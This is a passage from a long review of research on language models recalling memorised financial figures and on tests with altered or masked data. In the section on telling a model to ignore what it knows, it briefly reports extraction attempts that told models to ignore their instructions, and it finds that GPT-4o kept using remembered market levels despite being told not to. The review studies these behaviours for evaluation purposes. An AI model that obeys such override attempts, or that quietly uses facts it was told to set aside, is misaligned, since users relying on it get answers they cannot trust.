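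Kotawala then tested the model in two ways: by asking it for the value, and by using the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible continuations before it picks one. For each of 30 months, the second test compared the probability of the true value with those of four wrong ones: the true value with its sign reversed, the neighbouring month's value, a value from another series and a random number. Guessing would rank the true value first 20% of the time.

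| Times each value appeared | True value ranked first |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 20 | 93% |

At 20 appearances, the model also gave the exact value for all 30 months when asked. At five appearances, its answers had almost no correlation with the true values, although its probabilities showed that it had stored some information about them. In the best of the four runs at that level, the true value ranked first for 29 months, but the model stated it for only five months. When the true value did not rank first, it mostly ranked behind the value for a neighbouring month, so the model had stored the right series but was imprecise about the dates.

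This gap exists partly because choosing among five options is easier than producing a number unaided. But a model can fail an ordinary recall test and still retain a trace of the figure, which a suitable prompt might bring out. Sampling several answers might not reveal it, because the model could keep giving the neighbouring month's value instead. We can't infer from the experiment how large the gap is in commercial models, because they are far bigger and learn from mixed text instead of repeated training on one series.

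Kotawala used the probabilities that OpenAI's interface partly discloses for GPT-5.4 to measure the model's uncertainty, or entropy, at the start of each answer. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and one bit when two options split it equally. It averaged 0.21 bits for the market return, 0.78 for a related series that the model recalled poorly and 1.14 for invented series. GPT-5.4 gave a number in nearly every case, so the answers alone would not have shown this difference. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these probabilities.

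### Recognising a table without reciting it

Researchers have found a similar gap between reciting and recognising tables. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on eight widely used public tables. On an older type of test, which asks a model to reproduce a row, six of the models scored 0 out of 250 on Adult, a well-known table of people's incomes.

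Silvestri and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead. Some hid part of a row and offered five ways to fill the gap, and others showed five complete rows and asked which one was real. They repeated the questions on three altered versions of each table:

- In one, they redrew each column separately, which keeps the typical values but breaks the link between, say, a person's age and income.
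- In another, they replaced every value in a column with a different one by a fixed rule, so that the pattern across columns survived.
- In the third, they replaced the column names and categories with codes.

If a model does well on the real table and badly on the redrawn one, it is using the links between values in a row, not just the typical values. Four of the eight tables showed signs of earlier exposure. The threshold was low, since a model counted as contaminated if it beat random guessing on the real table. A model that has never seen a table of incomes could do that from general knowledge, such as the fact that older workers tend to earn more. Beating the other baselines, which use the frequencies of values in the table, is stronger evidence of exposure.

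### Earlier models and official statistics

Most of the detailed measurements are from older models. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, for the closing level of the S&P 500 on each of 8,488 trading days since 1990. Its average error was 0.61% for days before the cutoff and 16.9% for days after it. For unemployment, the average error before the cutoff was 0.03 percentage points. For monthly changes in US payrolls over the ten years before the cutoff, it was zero to two decimal places.

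GPT-4o recalled share prices more accurately for larger companies. Over the same ten years or so, its average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. Apple was an exception, with an average error of 36% since 1990, compared with 0.4% for Meta since its listing in 2012. Lopez-Lira and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the price record. Share splits may also have contributed. Almost all of Apple's error came from prices that were too low, which would happen if the model sometimes gave prices adjusted for later splits while the reference data were unadjusted.

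Official statistics have a similar problem, because statisticians revise them. In the Federal Reserve study by Crane and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 recalled unemployment and inflation well, with typical errors of 0.07 and 0.15 percentage points for the 2010s. It was much less accurate on GDP growth (1.07 points) and industrial production (2.60 points), where its figures followed booms and recessions but missed most of the quarterly swings. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that GPT-4o recalled GDP growth much better, but the two studies used different prompts as well as different models. Crane and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, which made Sonnet 4.6's recall worse in Kotawala's tests.

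When Claude was asked for GDP growth after all revisions, the mix of published figures that best predicted its answers was 59% revised and 41% first announced. When it was asked for growth as first announced, the best mix was 66% first announced and 34% revised. If growth was first announced as 2% and later revised to 3%, those weights give answers of about 2.6% and 2.3%, which match neither published figure.

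These weights describe averages of ten replies per quarter, so individual replies may have matched one published figure or the other. Either way, if a company has restated its revenue, anyone running a swapped-data test needs to look for the old figure, the restated one and values in between. Otherwise, some recalled answers will look like arithmetic errors.

Claude's errors also roughly doubled over the year or so before its training cutoff. Crane and colleagues suggest that less text about those months existed when Anthropic collected the data, since books and academic papers appear long after news reports. A model may therefore recall a company's latest results less reliably than those of two years earlier, even when both precede the cutoff.

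### Which companies' revenues models know

Company accounts are closer to what an analyst would ask about. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked several models for the revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies in individual years from 1980 to 2022, using up to 197,011 questions per model. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure.

Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, recalled the correct 2017 figure for 54% of companies but the correct 1995 figure for only 6%. For GPT-4o, a tenfold increase in a company's stock-market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. Answers were also more often correct for companies that had more retail investors or whose filings had more readers.

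The odds of a wrong figure also rose by about a tenth for the same tenfold increase in size. Shah and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to invent figures for the companies whose figures they often recall correctly. A model that gives no figure for an obscure manufacturer may readily give one for a famous retailer, whether or not it has memorised the right year's revenue. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) reports a similar divide in share-price predictions, with strong recall for companies such as Apple and Nvidia and almost random answers for obscure or newly listed ones.

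The 10% margin is too wide for growth rates. In the running example, the true revenue is $230m, so any answer from $207m to $253m would count as correct. Against the previous year's $200m, those answers imply growth of 3.5% to 26.5%. Conversely, a model may have memorised "up 15%" from a headline without memorising either year's revenue. A recall test before a swap should therefore check the exact figure that the swapped question requires, and each of the inputs separately.

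### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest way to try to stop a model from using an outcome it has memorised is to tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and US GDP growth, setting a false cutoff at the end of 2010 and checking whether the model's answers fell on the right side of 2.5%. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to the false cutoff and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time.

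Those figures come from the weakest version of the instruction. In that version, the system message (the standing instructions that come before the user's question) stated only that the model's knowledge ended in 2010, and the user's message asked for the GDP figure without mentioning any limit. When the user's message also asked the model to use only what was known by 2010, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters. The 40% is also uncertain because it is based on about six quarters.

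In another experiment, an explicit instruction did fail to stop a model from using what it remembered. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's level on a given day and told it not to use any knowledge from after the day before. For dates before the model's actual knowledge cutoff, its average error was 0.81%, only slightly higher than the 0.61% without the instruction. For dates after the cutoff, it was 17.2%. If the model had obeyed, its errors should have been about equally large in both periods.

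Kotawala had more success with a different aim, stopping models from stating the figures at all. A one-line instruction discouraging such answers blocked 479 of 480 attempts to get market returns out of Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, including attempts that told the model to ignore its instructions. Kotawala warns that more persistent or adaptive attacks could still get through. A model that doesn't state a figure may still use it in another answer, so the instruction doesn't make a test on old data any more reliable.

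### Hiding the company's identity

Masking removes details that identify the company or period in a text, to try to stop the model from using what it has memorised about them. The simplest form replaces the names of companies, people and products with placeholders. Entity neutering, which Engelberg and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a language model to remove anything that might identify the company, including dates, places and numbers. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) classes this method as anonymising the context as well as the identifiers.

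Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied entity neutering to the opening remarks of company earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to name the company, year and quarter. It named the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call. It did so 66% of the time for large companies overall and 31% of the time for small ones. For example, it identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen from remarks about retail backlogs, design centres and a large order for an unnamed customer.

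To recall a quarterly figure, a model needs to know the period as well as the company. GPT-4o got both the quarter and the year right for 93% of the Apple calls, but only 2% of the Meta calls and 1% of the Microsoft ones. Masking therefore failed to hide the company but hid the exact period fairly well, except for Apple's calls.

Companies are harder to identify from shorter texts. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time. That is five times the rate for random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave it a month of headlines together, it identified the seven biggest technology companies 70% of the time.

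The model also recognised companies from headlines published after its training ended. Its recognition rate across all companies was 29% for these headlines and 21% for earlier ones. It can't have memorised the later headlines, so it must have inferred the companies from what it had learned about their businesses. Recognising a company therefore doesn't show that a model has stored the document or the results in it.

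Newer models recognise companies too. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models correctly picked the company behind masked news from four candidates in 62% to 74% of cases. A guess based only on how much news each candidate usually generates would be right 28% of the time. The paper cautions that identifying a company "is not the same as remembering its returns".

Name swapping replaces details with real ones from another company's document instead of with placeholders. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (Greve and Sablica, 2025) gives the example of a call by the chipmaker AMD. Even with the company's name, executives and web address removed, a model could still recognise the call from a "Financial Analyst Day" on 6 May in New York. Swapping the date and place with those from another company's call would break that combination.

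One test swapped the names of organisations and products between passages on similar subjects in 35 earnings calls from early 2018. For the affected passages, the swap reduced the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right company from 93% to 60%, and GPT-4o's rate from 89% to 56%. Only about 4% of all passages were changed, because the program ran out of suitable pairs, so a model reading the whole call would still have the other 96% in their original form.

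Other evidence supports masking. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that Engelberg's group found neutered news stories kept much the same tone and predicted share prices about as well as the originals. In an earlier study, Glasserman and Lin found that a model made better predictions from headlines without company names, even for periods covered by its training. They attributed this to general impressions of a company distracting the model from the news. If that is right, masking can improve an analysis even when the model has no outcome to recall.

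*Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) uses masking sensibly. Before a model scores analysts' reports, the researchers hide the company's name and the analyst's target price but keep the other forecasts and the reasoning. They also score the reports with no masking and with each kind of masking alone, to see how much the result depends on masking.

Masking is of limited use when a swapped-data test involves calculations. A growth rate needs two revenue figures, so the tester can hide the company's name and the years but not the numbers, and the model may recognise the company from those. The tester can check for this by showing the model the masked accounts and asking it to name the company, although a wrong answer doesn't prove that the masking worked.

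### Whether the stored figure gets used

Kotawala tried to show that recalled figures influence other answers. Kotawala asked Sonnet 4.6 to rate how investors had felt about US shares in a given month, on a scale from −1 to +1. The scores correlated at 0.74 with the market's actual returns. When Kotawala removed the part of the scores that Sonnet's recalled returns could account for, the correlation fell to 0.02. Kotawala attributes 99.9% of the original link to recall.

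That conclusion is too strong. Sonnet's recalled returns had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones, so removing whatever matched them also removed nearly everything that matched the truth. The scores' correlation with the recalled returns was also 0.74, and from these three correlations alone the remainder works out as

(0.74 − 0.74 × 0.98) / √(1 − 0.74²) ≈ 0.02.

A model could have produced the same result by judging sentiment from its memory of news events, without recalling any returns. Kotawala's check on the years 1926 to 1965 suggests that Sonnet did something like this. It remembered those returns poorly, with a correlation of 0.31, yet its sentiment scores rose with the true returns almost as steeply as they did for later years.

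Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of an analyst who supplies data. They gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's closing levels for the previous two days and asked for the next one. It got the direction right 81% of the time for dates before its training cutoff and 54% for dates after it, so it was adding something from memory to the figures in the prompt. But when they again supplied two days of closing levels and asked instead for a "forecast", the advantage disappeared, even though the model had the same levels in memory. It got the direction right 49% of the time before the cutoff and 52% after it.

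In those experiments, the model could not calculate the answer from the supplied figures, because two past index levels don't determine tomorrow's. A growth rate can be calculated from two years of revenue, so the model has less need to draw on memory. Kotawala did not test whether supplying the actual series would stop a model from answering from memory. To find out, a tester has to supply data that contradict a figure the model is known to have stored.

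## Altered data in questions with one correct answer

Researchers first tested models on information that contradicted their stored knowledge using general-knowledge questions and school mathematics, and only later using company accounts. Some of the early results look alarming, but later work attributed them partly to careless editing of the text or stray numbers in the prompt, rather than to memory.

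### From swapped words to new numbers

In 2021, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* reported tests of a version of Google's T5 model that the researchers had trained further on a large set of questions and answers. In one example, a passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. After the researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", the model still answered that the US had fought Germany.

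On questions from that training set, the original answer made up 29.5% of the replies that gave either the original or the substitute. The share was only 1.5% on questions whose answers did not appear in the set, so most of the repeated answers came from that extra training. Larger models repeated the original answer more often, with the share on familiar questions rising from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Adding altered passages to the training reduced the 29.5% to 2.6%.

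The model repeated the original answer most often when that answer was a date or number. When a word replaced a number in the passage, the model still gave the original number at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. But these replacements were deliberately nonsensical, like "St Ives" for revenue of $230m, so the result is weak evidence of what the model does when one plausible figure replaces another.

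Xie and colleagues later showed that word-by-word editing partly explained why models kept their memorised answers. One edited sentence made London the capital of the USA but left the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." GPT-4 kept its original answer far less often when given the coherent passages described earlier. With two of them in the prompt, it chose that answer over theirs only 8.9% of the time. A tester who changes a company's revenue but not the commentary on it would create the same kind of inconsistency as the London sentence.

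*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the rules of a task instead of the facts in a passage, for example by rotating the directions in spatial reasoning questions. It tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 such tasks, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, though mostly better than chance. A separate check showed that GPT-4 usually understood the new rule, so misunderstanding does not explain the drop.

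The financial equivalent would be to ask for growth as a share of the later year's revenue. For a rise from $200m to $230m, the answer is 30 / 230, or 13.0%, whereas a model that applied the usual formula would give 15%. This tests whether a model can depart from a standard formula, which is a different skill from applying that formula to new data.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) is closer to a test with altered financial accounts. It turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and fell as the problems had more clauses. Adding a single irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

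Those irrelevant clauses contained numbers, so it was unclear whether the numbers or the extra text caused the errors. To test this, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, added either "He keeps running to exercise" or "He runs 60 meters each sprint" to a problem about a man who renovates a house. One sentence without a number made little difference to most models, but one with a number lowered the accuracy of all of them. OpenAI's o3 fell only from 97.4% to 95.7%, and to 93.9% when the irrelevant sentences outnumbered the real ones two to one. Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, fell from 63.5% to 47.5% and then to 12.0%. These errors came from using the wrong numbers in the prompt, not from recalling old answers.

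The researchers also deleted the sentence that asks the question, and models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time. They think this suggests that models may be working from memorised templates. But a reader can often guess the missing question. If a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%, the problem probably asks for his profit.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) also distinguished changes that leave the method of solution intact from changes that make it unusable. It made each kind of change to 279 of the hardest problems in a standard collection. When the problems needed a new method, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, and by 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models often applied the method they had learned without checking that it still worked, and did so more when the prompt included the original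 problem as an example. An analyst who pastes last year's calculation into a prompt as an example runs a similar risk if the company has since changed how it defines a measure.

### A test on whole documents

A school mathematics problem gives a model no facts about the world to recall, though the model may recognise the problem itself. To study recall of facts as well, Tighidet and colleagues applied the template method to factual documents about real subjects. Their benchmark, MemoReason, has 100 documents, mostly the opening sections of Wikipedia articles on well-known topics such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. Between ten and twelve of the documents are about companies.

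Each document has 12 questions, which combine four types of question with three types of answer. The questions ask the model to look up a fact, do arithmetic, work with dates and durations, or draw some other inference. The answer either changes when the document changes, stays the same, or is missing from the document, in which case the model should refuse. The researchers made ten altered versions of every document, with invented names, dates and numbers throughout. That gives 1,200 original questions and 12,000 altered ones.

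A program picks new values that satisfy the written rules and keep events in the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the questions and answers needed correction.

Models also scored lower on invented material in CofCA, an earlier benchmark, but it used different questions for the real and invented documents, so the invented set may have been harder. MemoReason's pairing avoids this problem because the question and the steps needed to answer it stay the same.

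The test covered nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, and eight open models with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters. The prompt's instructions were to use only the document and to reply with the answer alone.

### How far accuracy fell

All nine models did worse on the altered documents. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, accuracy fell by between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points, and every one of those falls was statistically significant. The table gives the change in points for six of the models, on questions whose answers changed:

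| Model | Arithmetic | Dates and durations | Other inference | Look-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.2 | −6.7 | −9.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −4.7 | −7.4 | −11.8 | −7.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | −6.9 | −4.6 | −8.1 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.3 | −4.4 | −10.0 | −5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.0 | −4.1 | −12.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −1.4 | −15.6 | −7.4 | −9.3 |

Scores on arithmetic questions, the type closest to calculating a growth rate, fell less than scores on general inference in every model, and the fall was significant in six of the nine. Tighidet and colleagues suggest this is because models get far more practice at arithmetic in training. The margins of error are wide because each type has only 100 questions. For Claude, the 95% range for the fall in arithmetic is 2.1 to 12.4 points.

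Over all 1,200 questions, including those whose answers did not change and those it should refuse, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on the original data and 92.30% on the altered data, the best of the nine models on both. Its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, so it made 1.78 times as many mistakes on the altered data.

A model with a small gap can still make many mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.37 points overall, but it answered just 78% of the original questions correctly.

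The researchers also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then recovered slightly when nearly all of them were replaced. The researchers attribute the dip to conflict between the altered facts and the real ones still in the text. Claude's lowest score was 91.88%, with 80% of the items replaced, and replacing all of them raised it by 0.42 points, or about five questions in 1,200. Six of the seven models tested this way recovered by between 0.42 and 0.87 points, and the seventh barely changed. The researchers do not claim that the recoveries are statistically significant.

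More reasoning raised accuracy without closing the gap. OLMo-3-7B comes in one version trained to write out its reasoning before answering and another that answers directly. On reasoning questions, the first scored 15.0 points higher on the original documents and 12.6 points higher on the altered ones, so the gap grew by 2.4 points. GPT-OSS-20B has a setting for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Original | Altered | Gap |
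| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

The changes in the gap are within the margin of error, but nothing here suggests that longer reasoning solves the problem in these models. The researchers used low reasoning effort for the main GPT-OSS results and did not vary Claude's reasoning effort.

### How often the original answer came back

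Tighidet and colleagues calculated a "shortcut rate", the share of a model's wrong answers that equal the original answer. On reasoning questions, it ranged from 1.0% to 3.2% and was 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They conclude that direct recall of the answer is not the main cause of failure.

The percentages are averages over questions, not over wrong answers. Suppose a model gets *w* of a question's ten altered versions wrong and gives the original answer in *m* of those *w*. The question's score is *m / w*, or zero if the model made no mistakes, and the shortcut rate is the average of these scores. A question therefore scores 100% if the model's only mistake was to repeat the original answer, while the many questions with no mistakes score 0% and lower the average.

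So we can't multiply Claude's 2.0% by its 325 wrong answers to count the repeats, but we can put limits on the number. Claude answered ten versions of each of 300 reasoning questions. An average of 2.0% over 300 questions means that the scores add up to about 6. There were therefore about 6 repeats if they all came from questions that Claude failed once, and about 60 if they all came from questions that it failed all ten times.

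Claude therefore repeated the original answer in between 0.2% and 2.0% of its replies, or 2% to 19% of its wrong answers. The researchers' conclusion still holds, because even at the upper limit most wrong answers were not repeats of the original answer, but the figure of "2% of failures" may be much too low.

For every model, the repeat rate (*m / 10*) can't exceed the shortcut rate (*m / w*), because *w* is never more than 10. So none of the nine models repeated the original answer in more than 3.2% of its replies to altered reasoning questions.

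Some of those matches with the original answers will be accidental, because many of the answers are small whole numbers, such as the years between two events, and the altered values stay fairly close to the originals. In the version of the test where every name and number is invented, little in the question points to the original answer, so most matches there are probably accidental.

### Real names beside altered numbers

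The low shortcut rates may be due to this lack of reminders. If the name "Toyota" prompts a model to recall Toyota's figures, removing the name removes that prompt. Analysts who supply restated accounts normally leave the company's name on them, so models may take the shortcut more often in practice.

Tighidet and colleagues addressed this in an appendix by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. The shortcut rate over all reasoning questions stayed between 1.95% and 3.22% for the four models they tested, and Claude's was 2.84%, up from 2.01%. They conclude that familiar names do not produce high rates of repetition, which is right. But on arithmetic questions, the rates clearly rose:

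| Model | Shortcut rate, everything invented | Shortcut rate, real names kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.6% | 3.4% |

The increase is 1.7 or 1.8 points in all three models. If the rates with invented names are mostly due to chance, the increase is a rough estimate of how much a familiar name adds to the rate. It is fewer than two questions out of 100, so it could easily be noise.

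The published counts of wrong answers also allow a comparison of arithmetic accuracy, which the researchers do not make themselves:

| Model | Original document | Real names, altered numbers | Everything invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 76.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 67.0% | 64.2% | 65.6% |

All three models did worst when real names appeared beside altered numbers, as they do in a restatement. The last two columns differ by only 1.4 to 3.7 points, which chance could easily produce with 100 questions. Claude's fall of nearly 11 points from its score on the original documents is less likely to be due to chance. It suggests that a model can become much less accurate when figures about a familiar subject are altered, even if it seldom repeats the old answer.

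MemoReason may make repetition look rarer than it would be with company results, partly because many of its original answers have probably never been published. An article may give the years in which a country was liberated and a council was formed, but few writers would state the number of years between them. Companies, by contrast, print their growth rates in the headlines of their press releases.

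The shortcut rate also counts only complete original answers. If a model took one date from the document and recalled the other, the study would record the mixed answer as an ordinary mistake. The researchers acknowledge that familiarity may affect intermediate steps in this way. They also did not ask the questions without the documents, which would have shown which answers the models had stored. The subjects are famous, so the researchers assumed the models had already been exposed to the information.

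Distinctive numbers may also prompt recall after the name has been removed. In *Reasoning or Recall?* (2026), researchers gave four models tables of values from unnamed mathematical functions and asked them to estimate further values. Some answers on well-known test functions were right to several decimal places, far closer than anyone could get from so few points. The models produced no such matches on a new function that the researchers composed. This looks like recall prompted by numbers alone, although a model could also have worked out the formula from a few telling values.

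### Why unfamiliar content is harder

If models seldom repeat old answers, something else must cause most of the lost accuracy. The best evidence for this comes from questions whose correct answer is the same in the original and altered documents. A model that repeated the original answer to one of these questions would be right, so repetition can't explain a fall in accuracy on them.

Three models took 400 such questions with only the names changed, with only the numbers and dates changed, and with both changed:

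| Model | Original | Names changed | Numbers and dates changed | Both changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.50% | 84.77% | 82.05% | 82.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 74.50% | 73.17% | 73.75% | 71.70% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 58.25% | 54.47% | 57.65% | 53.65% |

Qwen's accuracy fell significantly with new numbers, and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's fell significantly with new names. Neither change on its own had a clear effect on OLMo-3-7B-Think. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions of this kind when everything was invented, so the effect is weaker and less consistent than on questions whose answers change.

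This familiarity effect could have at least three causes. A model may use its memory to check or complete what it reads in a real document, which it can't do with an invented one. Invented names may be harder to keep track of than real ones. Or the altered documents may be a little less natural than the originals, despite the rules.

The results do not settle which of these matters most. Help from memory would explain why Claude failed the altered versions of 5.5% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original form, but failed the originals of only 2.1% of the questions it answered correctly in altered form. But if memory helped, accuracy should also fall more for subjects that appear more often in the training text. The researchers tested this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training text is open to search, by comparing the fall for each document with how often its names appeared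 in that text. They found no clear relationship, with a correlation of −0.10 and a margin of error that included zero.

The gap hardly changed when Tighidet and colleagues repeated the test on two models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, so random variation in the replies is not the cause.

If memory helps Claude with the original documents, its 97% score on them overstates how well it does arithmetic on supplied data, and the 90% score on the altered documents is nearer the truth. If invented names and awkward text make the altered documents harder, 90% is too low, and Claude would do better on genuine new accounts from a company it knows.

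### When a question needs both memory and new facts

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, reported a much more negative result. They asked questions such as "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, a model has to use the new fact about Paris and still recall that the Eiffel Tower is there.

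Their main test used causes and effects. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether some event causes a further one. The random baseline was 50%, since the answer was yes or no. They compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode:

- When the assumption agreed with common knowledge, such as that heavy rain causes flooding, the models scored between 90% and 100%.
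- When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, they scored between 60% and 75%.
- When it contradicted common knowledge, such as that heavy rain causes deserts to expand, they scored close to 50%.

Training GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score on new information to about 90% but improved its score on contradictions only slightly. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often fall back on stored knowledge and lack a reliable way to override part of it.

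The models' replies varied between using the stored facts and the new ones, so a score of 50% does not mean that they always ignored the assumption. The questions are also less clear-cut than the scoring implies. For example, a sensible person might well hesitate if asked whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth, assuming that heavy rain makes deserts expand. The basic prompt also ended by inviting the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", whereas MemoReason's prompt told models to use only the document. That invitation can't fully explain the poor results, because GPT-4o still did badly on contradictions when the prompt for step-by-step reasoning left it out.

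To rule out the explanation that companies train their models to stick to accepted facts, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts. After extra training on hypothetical questions, these models tended to repeat whatever the new assumption mentioned, even when it was irrelevant. When the hypothetical questions were part of the training from the start, accuracy approached 100%. The difficulty therefore depends on how a model learns and is not inherent to language models.

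The two studies test different things, so they do not really contradict each other. In MemoReason, the document contains every fact the model needs, so the model can safely ignore what it already knows about the subject. In Yamin and colleagues' test, a model can go wrong by ignoring its memory as well as by trusting it too much. Calculating a growth rate from two supplied revenue figures resembles MemoReason, because the model needs to recall only the formula. A hypothetical question can be closer to Yamin and colleagues' test. For example, an analyst might ask how profit would change if a company lost its largest customer. If the accounts do not name the customer, the model has to combine a new assumption with remembered facts.

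### Tests with financial tables

Financial tests add a difficulty that tests on short general documents lack, because a set of accounts contains hundreds of figures and a question needs only a few. In *V-FiLLM*, Larsen, Laurent and colleagues (2026) built each question from a chain of operations on table cells, so that a program could calculate the correct answer. They then changed only cells that the question did not need, so a model that used the right figures would give the same answer as before.

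| Change to irrelevant cells | Gemma-31B | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Some cells emptied | 78% | 72% |
| Some filled with absurd values | 82% | 70% |
| Digits replaced with similar-looking characters | 82% | 76% |
| Rows swapped with other companies' rows | 85% | 78% |

These scores come from tables laid out like a quarterly filing, with 100 questions for each change. The paper calls the tables synthetic when describing its data, but refers to "real" filings in its results. If the companies are invented, the models had no figures to recall, yet their accuracy fell by 13 to 26 points. In that case, a similar fall on altered accounts of a real company would not by itself be evidence of recall.

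The most striking result is also the least certain. Changing the units or scale cut Gemma's score to 3% and DeepSeek's to 22%, and Larsen and colleagues infer that both models read numbers without checking the labels. But the paper doesn't define this change, although it defines the others. Switching a table from thousands to millions would normally change the correct answer, so part of the drop may come from scoring replies against the original answer.

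The length of the calculation also affected accuracy. On unaltered tables in the same layout, Gemma got all the one-step questions right but only 72% of the four-step ones. Comparisons between original and altered accounts therefore need to keep the number of steps the same, or the altered version may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

Models also have to recall the formulas for most ratios. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models depend on being given the formula. Their benchmark, FinIndices, covers 384 financial measures and uses the full financial statements of 829 listed companies. These statements are mostly much longer than the extracts in older tests. Each question asks for either a single value or a table, and the tables average nearly eight values.

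| Model | Single value, with formula | Single value, without | Table, with formula | Table, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 58.2% | 72.8% | 34.0% |

Tong and colleagues call the drop in scores without formulas a collapse and attribute it to shallow pattern matching. The scoring exaggerates the drop for tables, because a table with one wrong value scores zero. If a table has 7.75 values and errors are independent, a score of 70.7% implies that about 96% of individual values are right, because 0.956^7.75 ≈ 0.707. A score of 38.2% implies about 88%. The loss is still serious, because the share of wrong values nearly triples.

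Many of the measures require knowledge beyond the formula. To calculate invested capital, a model has to decide which liabilities bear interest, because the balance sheet does not label them. To get profit for the latest twelve months from a first-half report, it must add the previous full year's profit to the half-year figure and subtract profit for the first half of that previous year. If these figures are $110m, $60m and $50m respectively, the answer is 60 + 110 − 50 = $120m. A model that skips these steps may report the $60m or the $110m. Both are in the accounts, but someone checking for recall could easily mistake the $110m for a remembered figure.

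Models may also lose some marks because they use different conventions. FinIndices accepts only the answer from one textbook formula, and a model without that formula might use another that analysts consider equally valid, as with the two versions of days sales outstanding. The benchmark tests whether a model can recall and apply the right method. It leaves companies' reported figures unchanged, so its scores don't show whether a model repeated an old result.

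None of these financial tests requires models to calculate a growth rate or ratio from a named company's real filing with altered figures. Panda's altered filings came from real companies, but the models only had to say whether the statements were consistent. The closest match is a handful of company documents in MemoReason that keep the real names but have changed numbers. Tighidet and colleagues do not report separate results for those documents, but they have released the data, so other researchers could run the comparison on newer models.

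## Altered data in forecasts and trading decisions

Researchers have tested models on altered data about Apple, Tesla and other well-known companies, but they asked for trading decisions instead of growth rates. A trading decision based on altered data has no correct answer, because nobody knows how the share price would have moved.

The tester therefore can't calculate a follow rate, but can still check whether the decision changed and sometimes whether it moved in a sensible direction. To interpret the result, the tester needs to know how often a careful investor would have changed the decision.

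### Trading agents in altered markets

*Profit Mirage*, the best-known study of this kind, tested five trading agents. These programs pass market data and news to a language model and turn its replies into decisions to buy, sell or hold. All five ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023.

The researchers chose ten large US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and Nvidia. For each, they picked 30 dates between January 2022 and June 2023, based on significant market events. They compared each agent's predictions on the real data with its predictions after alterations of several kinds:

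- They changed or removed key events, such as earnings reports and new regulations.
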